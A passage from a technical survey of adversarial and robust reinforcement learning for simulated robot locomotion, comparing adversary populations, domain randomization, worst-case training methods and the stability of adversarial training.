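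On the hopper, held-out returns rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. The researchers stopped at eleven, when their machines ran out of memory. They kept the total amount of simulation constant, so each adversary in a group of eleven learned from about a third as many steps as one in a group of four. They suspect that policies learn to exploit undertrained adversaries, but did not test this.

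### Domain randomization on the half-cheetah

The domain-randomization policies had trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that the validation grid covers, so they should have been hard to beat. They had the highest validation returns on the hopper and the ant, but on the half-cheetah their returns were about a third lower than those of the ordinary policies. The half-cheetah's friction coefficient varied between 0.1 and 0.9 times its normal value, and the policies became good at the lowest values but did much worse at higher ones.

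Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging, because a policy can give up return under some conditions to gain more under others, and partly to optimization. The validation score is an average over the same ranges, so a policy that maximized the average would have scored at least as well as an ordinary one. Training must therefore have failed to find such a policy. When they changed the friction range to between 0.5 and 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. To use domain randomization, the designer therefore had to know that friction would vary and also choose a range on which training worked, a choice the adversarial methods did not depend on.

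### Hand-placed forces and a population of two

Pinto and colleagues got clear improvements from one adversary, and Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that their own results differed because of where the adversary acted. Pinto's adversary pushed on points of the body that the researchers had picked as weak spots, whereas Vinitsky's could only interfere with the motors. The two studies also used different training algorithms and ranges of friction and mass, so the conjecture is plausible but unproven.

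Stanton and colleagues make the most direct argument for a general adversary, but they address the concern that one may not be enough by using two, an approach they credit to Vinitsky's work. Their "general adversary" is therefore a small population. They did not report results with only one, so we can't tell from their gains whether the second adversary was necessary.

Two adversaries may be too few for reliable protection. In the wind game, suppose that each adversary starts on a random side and stays there. Two adversaries then have an even chance of being on the same side, and if they are, the robot can lean against both. The chance that all are on the same side is one in four with three adversaries and one in sixteen with five. Real tasks have many more than two directions to push in, though many of them may be harmless.

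The argument that a designer can train a general adversary without listing the shifts still largely holds with several adversaries. The designer has to choose how many to train, but doesn't have to specify what each one should imitate.

### One adversary with a random input

Vinitsky and colleagues ask whether a population would still help if a single adversary could randomize properly. Such an adversary would receive the state and a random number z, drawn once per episode. It could then blow from the north when z is positive and from the south when z is negative. A large enough network could represent any finite population this way. Drawing a new z at every step would not work, because the gusts would again tend to cancel.

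The harder part is getting the adversary to use z. Its reward depends only on the harm it does, so variety alone earns no reward. If a north wind currently does the most harm, every update favours a north wind whatever the value of z. Because all values of z share the same weights, the adversary may learn to ignore z. The members of a population have separate weights, so one can keep producing a south wind while another switches to a north wind. Training could also reward variety directly. An earlier method, Active Domain Randomization, does something similar, using a population to choose simulator parameters and an explicit mechanism to keep its members different.

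Two recent papers come close to this question. *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) studies an adversary that chooses a probability distribution for a hidden variable before the episode starts, and proves a minimax principle for this game. The result supports randomizing once per episode, but the test problem is the board game Battleship, so it provides little evidence about locomotion. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing training often overfits to its own disturbances, so they use an adversary that randomizes. Their adversary addresses the same weakness in a different setting, where it falsifies the observations of a team of agents.

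### Training against the worst few

The wind game also shows a drawback of choosing evenly among adversaries. Suppose two of three adversaries blow 1 and the third blows −1. A robot that minimizes its average loss pushes with a = −1/3 and loses 1.78 against the third adversary. A robot that trains only on whichever wind is currently worse for it stays upright and never loses more than 1.

Dong and colleagues apply this idea to a population, which they call a herd. Each round of training with m adversaries has four steps:

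1. Run the policy against every adversary and estimate its return against each.
2. Update only the k adversaries that hold the policy to the lowest returns.
3. Run the policy against all m adversaries again, and pick the k worst a second time.
4. Update the policy using episodes against those k adversaries.

The policy trains on only the worst adversary when k = 1 and on the average over all m adversaries when k = m, as in Vinitsky's method. Values in between are meant to focus training on harmful cases without letting one very unlikely disturbance dominate. Training this way takes extra simulation, since the policy has to play every adversary twice per round.

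Dong and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives, using Pinto-style forces on the body. After training, they froze each policy and trained new adversaries to lower its return, repeating this from ten random starting points. The scores are normalized returns.

| Task | Test | No adversary | One | Plain population | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
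| Hopper | New adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah | Undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Half-cheetah | New adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Two-legged walker | Undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Two-legged walker | New adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

On the half-cheetah and the walker, training against one adversary gave almost no protection from a new one, even though both adversaries applied the same kind of force. This confirms the weakness seen in the swap test and suggests that placing the forces by hand does not remove it. Training against the plain population worked better on the hopper but halved the walker's return without disturbances. So using several adversaries does not always help, and how training uses them also matters.

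The herd also did clearly better than the other methods when mass and friction changed together on the hopper and half-cheetah. On the walker, it did about as well as the others. To see which part of the method mattered, the researchers tried updating every adversary instead of the worst k. On the hopper, that version did much worse and performed poorly even against the worst adversary from its own training.

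Their theory is less convincing as a guide to how many adversaries to use. One theorem considers fixed adversaries drawn at random. If one in ten possible adversaries is nearly as harmful as the worst, 29 draws include such an adversary with 95% probability. If only one in a hundred is, 299 draws are needed. Among networks with random weights the proportion is probably far smaller, which is a good reason to let the adversaries learn. Another theorem is meant to show that a modest number of sufficiently different adversaries is enough, but it doesn't establish this, because the inequality as printed gives a minimum size for such a set rather than a maximum.

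### Growing a population by best responses

Instead of fixing the number of adversaries beforehand, training can add one whenever the current policy has a weakness that no existing adversary exploits. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, do this with a method called GRAD. It keeps a population of policies as well as one of adversaries, and repeats these steps:

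1. Play every policy against every adversary and record the average returns in a table.
2. Find the mixed equilibrium of the game in which players may choose only from the table.
3. Train a new policy against adversaries drawn from that mixture, and add it to the policies.
4. Train a new adversary against policies drawn from the equilibrium mixture of policies, and add it to the adversaries.

In the wind game, suppose the method starts with a robot that pushes −1 and a wind of 1. The robot's push is already the best reply to that wind, but the adversary's best reply to the robot is a wind of −1, so that wind joins the population. In the next round the adversary always uses the new wind, and a robot that pushes 1 joins. The equilibrium now mixes the two robots equally, and likewise the two winds. The best reply to this mixture of winds is an upright robot, which joins in the third round. No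 wind can make the upright robot lose more than 1, so the search ends. The adversary never has to move gradually from one wind to the other, which is where the single adversary got stuck.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium for episodes of limited length with a fixed number of discrete actions. The proof doesn't cover continuous torques or the errors neural networks make when learning a best reply. Methods of this type can also take exponentially long to converge in the worst case. The result may be a mixture of policies, so a robot might have to store several and pick one at random for each episode.

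A growing population also requires more computation, because each new member must play all the opponents already in the table. *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) resizes its ensemble during training to limit the computation a large one requires. It randomly removes opponents, restores earlier ones or swaps one for another, and it scores each ensemble with a formula that weighs robustness against a penalty for each member.

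GRAD also introduces an adversary whose disturbances must change gradually. Liang and colleagues point out that an ordinary adversary may simulate a strong wind from one direction and reverse it at the next step, which seldom happens with real wind. Their adversary has the usual limit ε on each disturbance and a second limit, generally ε/5, on the change from one step to the next. With a limit of ε/5, a full reversal takes at least ten steps.

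On five simulated robots, GRAD held up better than earlier methods against newly trained adversaries, with and without the second limit. A robot trained with a leading rival method kept its balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side when the disturbances changed gradually. Many of these attacks falsified the robot's sensor readings, so the results are only indirect evidence about robustness to changes in friction and mass. Ten hopper steps last only 0.08 seconds, so even this wind can reverse very quickly. An adversary that pushes in one direction for a whole episode, as in the original wind example, is a different test.

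### Ensembles of disturbers since 2025

*Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to herding by the same researchers, replaces the worst few adversaries with a probability distribution over adversaries. It identifies two errors in ordinary minimax training that do not cancel out. Training is too optimistic when it fails to find the worst adversary, and too pessimistic when the permitted adversaries include implausible ones. The new method searches for the worst distribution over adversaries and trains the policy to raise the lower quantile of its returns under that distribution. Nakanishi and colleagues describe the method as an ensemble of typically about ten disturbers. A simplified version needs less computation and loses little performance, which matters because the main practical argument for a single adversary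 is the computation needed to train an ensemble.

Other recent work, including that of Lee and Lee, keeps one adversary and tries to train it better. *UACER* uses several critics but only one adversary, so its ensemble improves return estimates without making the disturbances more varied. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a single disturbance policy inside a learned model of the environment. It stores the model's prediction for each imagined step, so training can replay old situations against the latest adversary and generate new next states with little overhead. This does not by itself stop the adversary from settling on one kind of disturbance.

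## Studies of adversary strength and training stability

Designers must choose how strong each adversary may be, as well as how many to train. A very weak adversary adds little to ordinary training, and a policy cannot learn against a very strong one. The right strength can also vary within a single task.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a narrow bridge. If crossing takes ten steps and the adversary has a 1% chance of knocking the robot off at each step, the robot gets across 90% of the time. At 10% per step, it succeeds in 35% of attempts. At 50%, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so the learner rarely gets the reward on the far side. On open ground, the same push only sets the robot back a step or two. An attack budget that suits open ground can therefore ruin training at the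 bridge. With strong pushes near the bridge, the policy can at least learn to take a detour if there is one, but otherwise it learns only to stay away from the goal.

An unrestrained adversary can also overwhelm a simulated walker. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* plots 50,000 states from a walker's training against such an adversary. Many show a low, tilted torso and almost no forward speed, so the policy spent much of its practice falling over. An adversary can also become too weak to be useful. According to *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026), an adversary without constraints tends to end up producing either physically impossible winds or no wind at all.

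### How sensitive the result is to ε

Stanton and colleagues varied ε from about exp(−8) to exp(0), or from 0.0003 to 1 standard deviation of the state, and measured the area under the return curve for changed masses and changed friction. A budget of ε = exp(−5) worked well on the hopper, the two-legged walker and the ant. On the half-cheetah and the humanoid, no budget improved on ordinary training for either kind of shift. The graphs suggest that the losses from a bad choice of ε can be larger than the gains from a good one, since the best budget raised the hopper's area by roughly a quarter, while the worst budgets reduced the ant's and the half-cheetah's to almost nothing.

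The earlier worked example of a single update shows why the useful range of ε is narrow. The critic's estimate was 350 without an adversary and settled near 275 at ε = exp(−5). With the same slope, it would settle near 346 at exp(−8), where the adversary has little effect, near 147 at exp(−4), and below zero at exp(−3). The loss at each step is proportional to ε, but it accumulates over about a hundred steps, so raising ε from exp(−5) to exp(−3) is enough to turn a moderate handicap into a hopeless one.

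The graphs that support exp(−5) plot scores on the same kinds of shift as the main experiments, so someone who didn't know the coming shifts could not have drawn them. Stanton and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the largest ε that leaves the nominal return intact. Their rule also favours weak adversaries, which add tolerance efficiently in the one-number control problem solved earlier. There, accepting a 1% rise in nominal cost would give about half of the extra tolerance to faster-growing errors that a 3.4% rise gives.

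Applying the rule requires several training runs per budget, because returns vary between runs and a designer must distinguish a real drop in return from chance. The rule also does not identify tasks, like the half-cheetah and humanoid, where the budget it selects adds no robustness.

### A linear system that alternating updates destabilize

Even at a sensible strength, the order and number of updates can ruin training. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed this for linear systems with quadratic costs, where it is possible to calculate everything exactly. One of their examples has a single state x, which the policy should bring to zero. With the signs arranged so that a larger k means a stronger correction, it is

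x′ = (2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15l) x.

The policy sets k and the adversary sets l. Each step adds (1 + k² − 2.07l²)x² to a loss that the policy minimizes and the adversary maximizes. The last term penalizes the adversary for pushing. At the equilibrium, k is 5.50, l is 0.88, and x shrinks to 36% of its previous size at every step.

If training starts from k = 4.6 with no adversary, the policy looks sound because x shrinks to 63% of its previous value at every step. The algorithm of Pinto and colleagues would then hold this policy fixed while the adversary improves. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is 37 when l = 0, 51 when l = 1, 103 when l = 2 and 513 when l = 2.4. At about l = 2.47, errors stop shrinking and the cost becomes infinite. The adversary has no best strategy, so each update strengthens its push until the system is unstable. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen even with extremely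 small steps.

A better starting policy does not solve the problem if each player trains for too long in its turn. Starting from k = 6.6, the adversary does have a best strategy, l = −2.56, which is negative because this policy overcorrects and the adversary amplifies the overshoot. The policy then trains against that fixed adversary, with a cost per step of (k² − 12.6)x². If it trains long enough for k to fall below 3.55, this cost becomes negative because the adversary's penalty for pushing exceeds the policy's own costs. Larger errors then lower the policy's total cost, so further training keeps weakening its correction. k approaches 2.92, at which errors no longer shrink. A policy with that k would fail even without an adversary, because x would grow by 38% at every step.

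### The condition that restores convergence

The cure of Zhang and colleagues has two parts, a condition on the first policy and a schedule of updates. The condition concerns g, the ratio of errors to disturbances in the small-gain theorem, with each disturbance weighted by its price. It requires the first policy to stabilize the undisturbed system and to have g below 1. In the example,

g = 0.104 √(1 + k²) / (1 − |2.7 − 0.45k|).

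This gives g = 1.33 for the bad start at k = 4.6, 0.95 for k = 6.6 and 0.75 at the equilibrium. Any k between 3.78 and 8.22 stabilizes the undisturbed system, but only values between about 4.95 and 6.66 also keep g below 1, so most policies that stabilize the system without an adversary are unsafe starting points.

The schedule uses two nested loops. The inner loop trains the adversary until it finds its best reply to the current policy, and the outer loop then updates the policy by one small step. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets the condition and the steps are small enough, every later policy also meets it and training converges to the equilibrium at a rate of order 1/N, where N is the number of policy steps.

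When a start fails the condition, they adjust the policy until g is below 1 before beginning adversarial training. After they repaired the k = 4.6 start this way, the two players reached the equilibrium even when alternating single steps. Simultaneous steps also worked in most simulations from a repaired start, though without a proof. Some schedules with several adversary updates per policy update failed even from a good start.

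These results suggest problems that might arise with neural networks, but do not establish that they will. The examples use exact gradients, whereas a network's gradients have to be estimated from noisy episodes, and Zhang and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work. They also penalize their adversary for its pushes but set no maximum. Pinto and Stanton do limit their adversaries' pushes, and a limited push cannot drive a stable linear system to infinite cost. But a hopper is not linear, and a limited push can tip it past the angle at which the episode ends.

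The warning about starting policies seems the most relevant, because Pinto's algorithm begins with random weights and a random policy can withstand only a very weak adversary. Training without an adversary first would help, but the start at k = 4.6 shows that a policy can do well alone and still be unready to train against one. The warning about schedules is harder to apply. The proven schedule updates the adversary many times for each policy step, but Tessler and colleagues got good results on most tasks in their probabilistic version with the reverse, ten policy updates for each adversary update.

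### Adjusting the strength during training

One remedy is to change the adversary's strength as the policy improves. The quadcopter-landing study targets a 30% win rate for the adversary. After each batch of episodes, it raises the intensity of the simulated turbulence by 5% if the adversary won fewer than 20%, lowers it by 5% if the adversary won more than 40%, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Fixed upper and lower limits keep the turbulence physically plausible. If the intensity rises after every batch, it doubles in about 15 batches.

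*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) starts with a policy trained on recorded data, then disturbs it with a probability that is fixed, rises steadily or adjusts to the policy's performance. The steady rise hurt performance without disturbances. It continues whether or not the policy is coping, so later updates mostly teach the policy to handle disturbances and do too little to reinforce ordinary control. Adjusting the probability to the policy's performance reduced this loss and kept the policy robust.

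Such schedules need a measure of the policy's performance, which every designer has, but they do not need a list of shifts. They set one strength for the whole task at a time, so they do not help with the bridge, where the right strength depends on where the robot is standing.

### Making strong pushes expensive

Zhai, Luo and colleagues, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022), took an earlier approach based on H-infinity control. They observe that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy, so the adversary gets ahead and distorts the experience from which the policy learns. Their method constrains both players with a *dissipation inequality*. In its standard form, this requires a measure of stored energy whose increase at each step is no more than

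g² × (size of the disturbance)² − (size of the error)².

Summing the inequality over all steps shows that the total error is at most g times the total disturbance, plus a term for the initial energy. A policy and an adversary that satisfy the inequality therefore cannot diverge together as they did in the linear example. In simulation, Zhai and colleagues found that the constraint made controllers more robust to changes in the environment and let them handle stronger adversaries. Lee and Lee object that such constraints require extra tuning and computation.

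Their own alternative, introduced earlier, rewards the adversary for the ratio of the policy's cost to the squared size of its pushes. To train on this ratio, Lee and Lee take its logarithm, which turns it into a difference:

ln(total cost) − ln(total squared push).

A second critic estimates the total squared push. The policy's update differs from the usual one only in length, so the method works entirely by restraining the adversary.

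Under this formula, the adversary could raise the ratio without limit by pushing less and less, because every episode starts slightly off balance and the cost is above zero even without a push. Lee and Lee add 1 to each denominator in the update, which in effect compares (cost + 1) with (squared push + 1). This keeps the ratio finite, but an adversary facing a good policy would still maximize it by not pushing. Against their finished policy for the double pendulum, a steady push of 2 raises the cost from 0.08 to 0.62, but its squared total is about 350. The adjusted ratio is then about 0.005, compared with 1.08 for no push. Small pushes raise the ratio only while the policy is poor enough for them to topple it. The method may therefore weaken the adversary automatically as the policy improves. A plot of the adversary's force over training would show whether it does.

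On the double pendulum, the policy never fell under constant forces of up to 2. At a force of 4, it fell in 8% of episodes, while the rival methods fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's training limit of 5, the policy fell in 78% of episodes and the rival methods in 87% to 100%.

Part of this lead comes from better training in general. With no force and unchanged masses, the policy's cost was 0.08, about a thirtieth of that of the ordinarily trained policy, which apparently had not learned the task in the 100,000 steps allowed. On the single pendulum, which ordinary training handles well, the new method raised the average undisturbed cost from 0.61 to 1.91, though its results varied so much between runs that the increase could be due to chance.

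### Keeping part of the return within reach

Schott and colleagues address the bridge example by letting the adversary's strength depend on the state. For each state and action, they consider the best return possible without an adversary and the best possible against the strongest one. An attack is *reward-preserving* if the policy can still achieve the lower return plus at least a fraction α of the gap between the two. For example, if the returns are 350 and 50 and α is 0.6, the adversary may do anything that still allows a return of at least 50 + 0.6 × 300 = 230. This permits large disturbances on open ground but only small ones in the middle of the bridge.

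Finding these returns exactly would mean solving the whole task again for every possible attack. The practical version estimates them with critics that take the size of the attack as an additional input. At each step it works as follows:

1. Try 40 sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and find the largest that still meets the condition.
2. Draw the actual size at random from a distribution that exceeds this limit only 1% of the time.
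3. Apply an attack of that size in whatever direction an existing method recommends.

The random draws expose the critics to both weak and strong attacks. The average draw is only about 22% of the permitted size, so training is milder than one would expect from the limit.

Schott and colleagues tested this on a half-cheetah policy that had trained for 20 million steps without an adversary, then trained for another 30 million with one. Policies trained at a single attack size did well at that size and poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes protected against a wider range of attacks, but the reward-preserving method with α = 0.6 did better at every size tested, including zero. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked reasonably well, so performance appears less sensitive to α than to ε.

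All of those attacks falsified the sensor readings. For changes in the dynamics, the only evidence comes from a small grid world where the correct transition probabilities are known. Ordinary worst-case planning was so cautious there that it avoided the path to the goal, while the reward-preserving version with α = 0.3 reached it. The half-cheetah results also come from only three training runs per setting, and the researchers chose α and the maximum attack size by comparing results on the same attacks. The idea fits the dilemma better than any fixed budget does, but nobody has yet shown that it helps a robot handle changed dynamics, such as a slippery floor.

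### Steadier critics and a gentler adversary

An adversary also disturbs training by making the critic's job harder, because the return from a given action keeps changing as the adversary learns. *UACER* responds with five critics for each player and combines them as

average of the critics + β × their standard deviation.

The weight β starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19 by the end of training. If the five critics' estimates are 340, 345, 350, 355 and 360, the combined value is 358 at the start and 351.5 at the end. Soft actor-critic usually takes the lowest estimate, which here would be 340. The argument for optimism is that adversarial training is already pessimistic, and more pessimism discourages the policy from trying actions that would work. Experiments support this argument. The researchers removed three parts of the method in turn, and performance fell most when they replaced the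 optimistic formula with the minimum. Using more than five critics brought no further gain on the two tasks where they varied the number.

The method's theory is weaker. It assumes that every critic is right on average, which is most of what needs to be proved, and it treats the average of only five critics as exact. *UACER* also claims that the method inherits a convergence guarantee from earlier adversarial training, including Pinto's, but the linear examples of Zhang and colleagues contradict this.

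To measure stability, the researchers tested each policy under changed physics every five rounds and averaged the percentage drops from one test to the next. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole, the average drop was 17% for UACER, 56% for a Pinto-style adversary and 61% for ordinary training. On a hopping task, the drops were 28%, 30% and 33%, in the same order. Training without an adversary was at least as unsteady on these two tasks, so the adversary cannot be the main source of instability there. On the half-cheetah, ordinary training was the steadiest, with an average drop of 4.5% against 7.7% for UACER.

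The same group's 2026 method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* sets it to

−(the policy's reward + R),

where R measures how close the robot is to failing. For the walker, R grows when the torso sinks below 1.2 metres, leans or moves too fast. An adversary that keeps pushing a stumbling walker now loses reward through R, so it learns to ease off and attack when the walker is steady. On the walking task, this gave higher and more consistent returns than ignoring the risk. Reversing the term, so that the adversary pressed harder on a stumbling robot, badly disrupted training. The designer must list the signs of failure for each robot, but that requires knowledge of the robot and not of the coming shifts.

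RACER's other component penalizes disagreement between the two critics, and its benefit is doubtful. If the critics estimate 60 and 40 and the target is 50, the published formula with the recommended weight of 0.0001 pulls the critics together about a millionth as strongly as the ordinary loss does. A penalty this weak should not matter, yet the walker's average score under changed physics was 264 with the recommended weight and 214 with no penalty. It was 205 with a weight ten times larger and 239 with one ten times smaller. Each average has a spread of about 50 over five runs, so chance is a likelier explanation for these differences than the penalty.

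### Changed physics or a new adversary

UACER and RACER both build on QARL, an earlier method that makes the adversary gradually more competent during training. Both evaluate their policies in parameter sweeps without an adversary and against new adversaries trained while the policy is frozen. In the sweeps, each reports higher average returns than the methods it is compared with on all four of its tasks. The table gives their results against the new adversaries, where a perfect score is 500.

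| Task | Pinto-style adversary | QARL | UACER | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 | 300 ± 47 |
| Half-cheetah | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 | 310 ± 27 |
| Hopper, hopping | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | – |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | – | 190 ± 191 |
| Pole, swinging up | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 | – |
| Pole, balancing | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | – | 499 ± 0 |

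The two papers give identical figures for the older methods on the walker and half-cheetah, but *UACER* reports the spreads as standard errors and the RACER paper reports them as standard deviations. With five runs, the two differ by a factor of more than two. UACER's 84-point lead on the walker is convincing if the spreads are standard deviations, but could be chance if they are standard errors. Its lead on the hopping task is convincing either way. RACER's leads are all small enough to be chance under either reading, and the older UACER scores higher on the two tasks that both methods share.

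Neither paper tests an ordinary policy against a newly trained adversary. *UACER* leaves soft actor-critic out of this comparison because it has no adversary, and RACER's table lists soft actor-critic's score without disturbances. But a new adversary can be trained against any frozen policy, and Dong and colleagues included ordinary policies in the same kind of test. Without that baseline, the results rank adversarial methods but cannot show how much protection adversarial training adds.

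The two kinds of test can also give different results. Dong and colleagues' herd of adversaries doubled the walker's score against new adversaries, but did only about as well as other methods when mass and friction changed. Lee and Lee similarly found a clear gain under constant pushes but an uncertain one under changed masses.

The sweep is more direct evidence of robustness to unspecified shifts, because it changes the physics in ways the adversary was not built to imitate. A new adversary applies the same kind of disturbance as the old one, so it mainly tests whether training solved the training game. That test still matters because the minimax guarantee depends on it, but it overstates the guaranteed return if the new adversary misses the worst disturbance.

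A sweep loses much of its value if the designer has already used it to choose ε or a penalty weight, because the shifts are then no longer unknown. The budget rule of Stanton and colleagues and the 30% win rate avoid this problem because both rely only on what happens during training. A stricter experiment would use one of these rules to set the adversary's strength before running the sweep.

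## Comparisons with training on listed shifts

The main alternative to training a general adversary is to list the shifts and train the policy on them. Domain randomization samples from the list at random. Other methods search it for the shifts that hurt the policy most, which answers Pinto's objection that averaging over shifts is risk-neutral. All of these methods need a simulator with parameters that a designer can name, adjust and give ranges to.

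### Training on the worst draws

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues proposed the simplest such search in *EPOpt* (2016), a year before Pinto's adversary. It uses an ensemble of simulators that differ in listed parameters such as mass and friction, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw parameter values many times and run an episode with each draw.
2. Rank the episodes by return and discard all but the lowest few, for example the worst tenth.
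3. Update the policy using only the episodes that remain.

Suppose a fast policy earns 3,500 in nine draws out of ten and 500 in the other, while a steady policy earns 3,000 in all of them. Randomization favors the fast policy because its average is higher, at 3,200. Training on the worst tenth favors the steady policy, which earns 3,000 in its worst draws, while the fast one earns 500. This training requires more simulation because nine tenths of the episodes are not used in the update. MRPO, a later method derived from it, improves both the average and the worst cases, and *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used MRPO as the strongest existing baseline.

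### Searching the list with a critic

Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (2022), replaced the sorting of episodes with a learned search. Their algorithm, M2TD3, gives the critic an extra input ω, which holds the values of the listed parameters. Q(s, a, ω) then estimates the return in an environment with those values, while the policy still sees only the state. The algorithm keeps five candidates for the worst ω:

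1. At the start of each episode, draw ω near one of the candidates, run the policy with those parameters, and store ω with every transition.
2. Train the critic on the stored transitions.
3. Find the candidate with the lowest average Q. Move it a small step toward lower Q, and move the policy a small step toward higher Q at that candidate.
4. Redraw any candidate that is too close to another or is rarely the worst.

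Using several candidates, like using a population of adversaries, guards against a single one getting stuck. On the task of balancing a pole of unknown mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors are around 100, so the gain from one candidate to five could be due to chance.

The small simultaneous steps also matter, as Tanabe and colleagues show with a game in which one player chooses x to raise y² − x² + cxy and the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If c = 3 and the players take turns finding their best replies, the best x is 1.5y and the best y is −1.5x. Starting from x = 1, they move to y = −1.5, x = −2.25, y = 3.375, and keep getting farther from the solution. With small simultaneous steps, they spiral in to zero. Pinto's algorithm alternates between the players, and would fail in the same way if each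 trained for long enough in its turn.

The experiments covered 19 tasks with one to three listed parameters each. The researchers trained ten policies per method, tested them at ten values of every parameter and recorded the lowest return. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomization on 13 tasks and a lower one on six. Domain randomization had the higher average return over the same ranges on 13 tasks, and M2TD3 had the higher average on six. On the pole task, the worst-case return was 318 with randomization and 822 with M2TD3. On the half-cheetah task with one parameter, the worst-case returns were nearly equal, at 3,140 and 3,190, but the average was 5,930 with randomization and 3,890 with M2TD3.

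A method that perfectly optimized worst-case return would never lose on that measure. Two of the six losses were on tasks with deliberately narrow ranges, where randomization reached 6,760 to the worst-case method's 5,270 on the half-cheetah and 3,420 to its 2,880 on the hopper. If the return hardly varies over the range, the average is close to the worst case and is easier to optimize.

Tanabe and colleagues also ran a version of Pinto's method, which did worse than randomization in the worst case on 18 of the 19 tasks. This is weak evidence against general adversaries, because the adversary set the listed parameters and applied no forces. This version also used DDPG, whereas randomization used TD3, a later and more stable algorithm. The older algorithm explains only part of the gap, because M2TD3 rebuilt on DDPG still beat this version of Pinto's method on most tasks.

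### An adversary that may change the parameters only slowly

Much of the trouble with an adversary that sets parameters may come from how fast it can change them. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) limits this speed. At each step, the adversary sees the state, the policy's action and the current parameters, then adjusts three listed parameters per robot. Each parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the total change is limited to 0.001 per step, so crossing one parameter's range takes at least 1,000 steps, the length of a full hopper episode. This adversary can imitate a part that gradually wears, but it can't give a cart high drag while the cart speeds up and low drag while the cart brakes.

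They added this limit to M2TD3 and to a Pinto-style adversary, which again set parameters rather than applying forces. The table gives averages over five simulated robots and ten training runs, on a scale where an ordinary TD3 policy scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. In the drifting test, a newly trained adversary changes the parameters at the slow rate. In the fixed tests, the parameters stay constant within each episode.

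| Training method | Drifting, worst case | Fixed, worst case | Fixed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Pinto-style adversary | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Pinto-style, slowed | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3, slowed | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |

The unrestricted Pinto-style adversary produced policies with a lower average return than ordinary training. Slowing the adversary raised the average return to roughly that of randomization. The drifting test favours the slowed methods because it uses the same speed limit as their training, but they also did better when the parameters stayed fixed. This supports the suspicion from the theory of rectangular sets that an adversary that can choose freely at every step makes a policy needlessly cautious. The ranking in the fixed worst case is less certain, since the spreads there range from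 about 0.6 to 1.3.

One version of the policy also received the previous state and action, from which it might infer the current parameters. When trained with slowed M2TD3, this version scored 2.10 in the drifting test, compared with 2.90 for the version without the extra inputs. The lower score was due entirely to the humanoid. On the other four robots, the extra inputs raised the average from 2.62 to 2.98.

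### RAPO

Kim and Sreenath's method RAPO, from *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (April 2026), joins a list to an adversary that acts at every step. It works as follows:

1. Build an ensemble of simulators with different values of the listed parameters.
2. For each simulator k, compute h, the critic's average value for the states to which that simulator leads.
3. Weight each simulator in proportion to exp(−βh), so that harmful simulators count for more.
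4. For each state and action, sample several next states from the weighted ensemble and put a pessimistic average of their values V(s′) into the critic's target:

−(1/η) ln( average of exp(−ηV(s′)) ) − ε/η.

5. Update the policy with PPO, using those targets.

Two budgets limit how far β and η may shift the probabilities, and a small network, the trajectory-level adversary, predicts η for each state and action. Suppose three simulators have average values of 350, 345 and 330. With β = 0.05, their weights change from a third each to 20%, 26% and 54%. The same degree of pessimism, applied to three equally likely next states with those values, lowers the target's estimate from the plain average of 341.7 to 337.9. Taking the minimum would give 330, which the budget does not normally permit.

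RAPO's adversary can only choose among outcomes that the listed parameters produce, because each simulator deterministically predicts one next state. The adversary is therefore not general in the sense of Pinto or Stanton. Like domain randomization, RAPO does not train the policy on shifts that have no counterpart in the ensemble.

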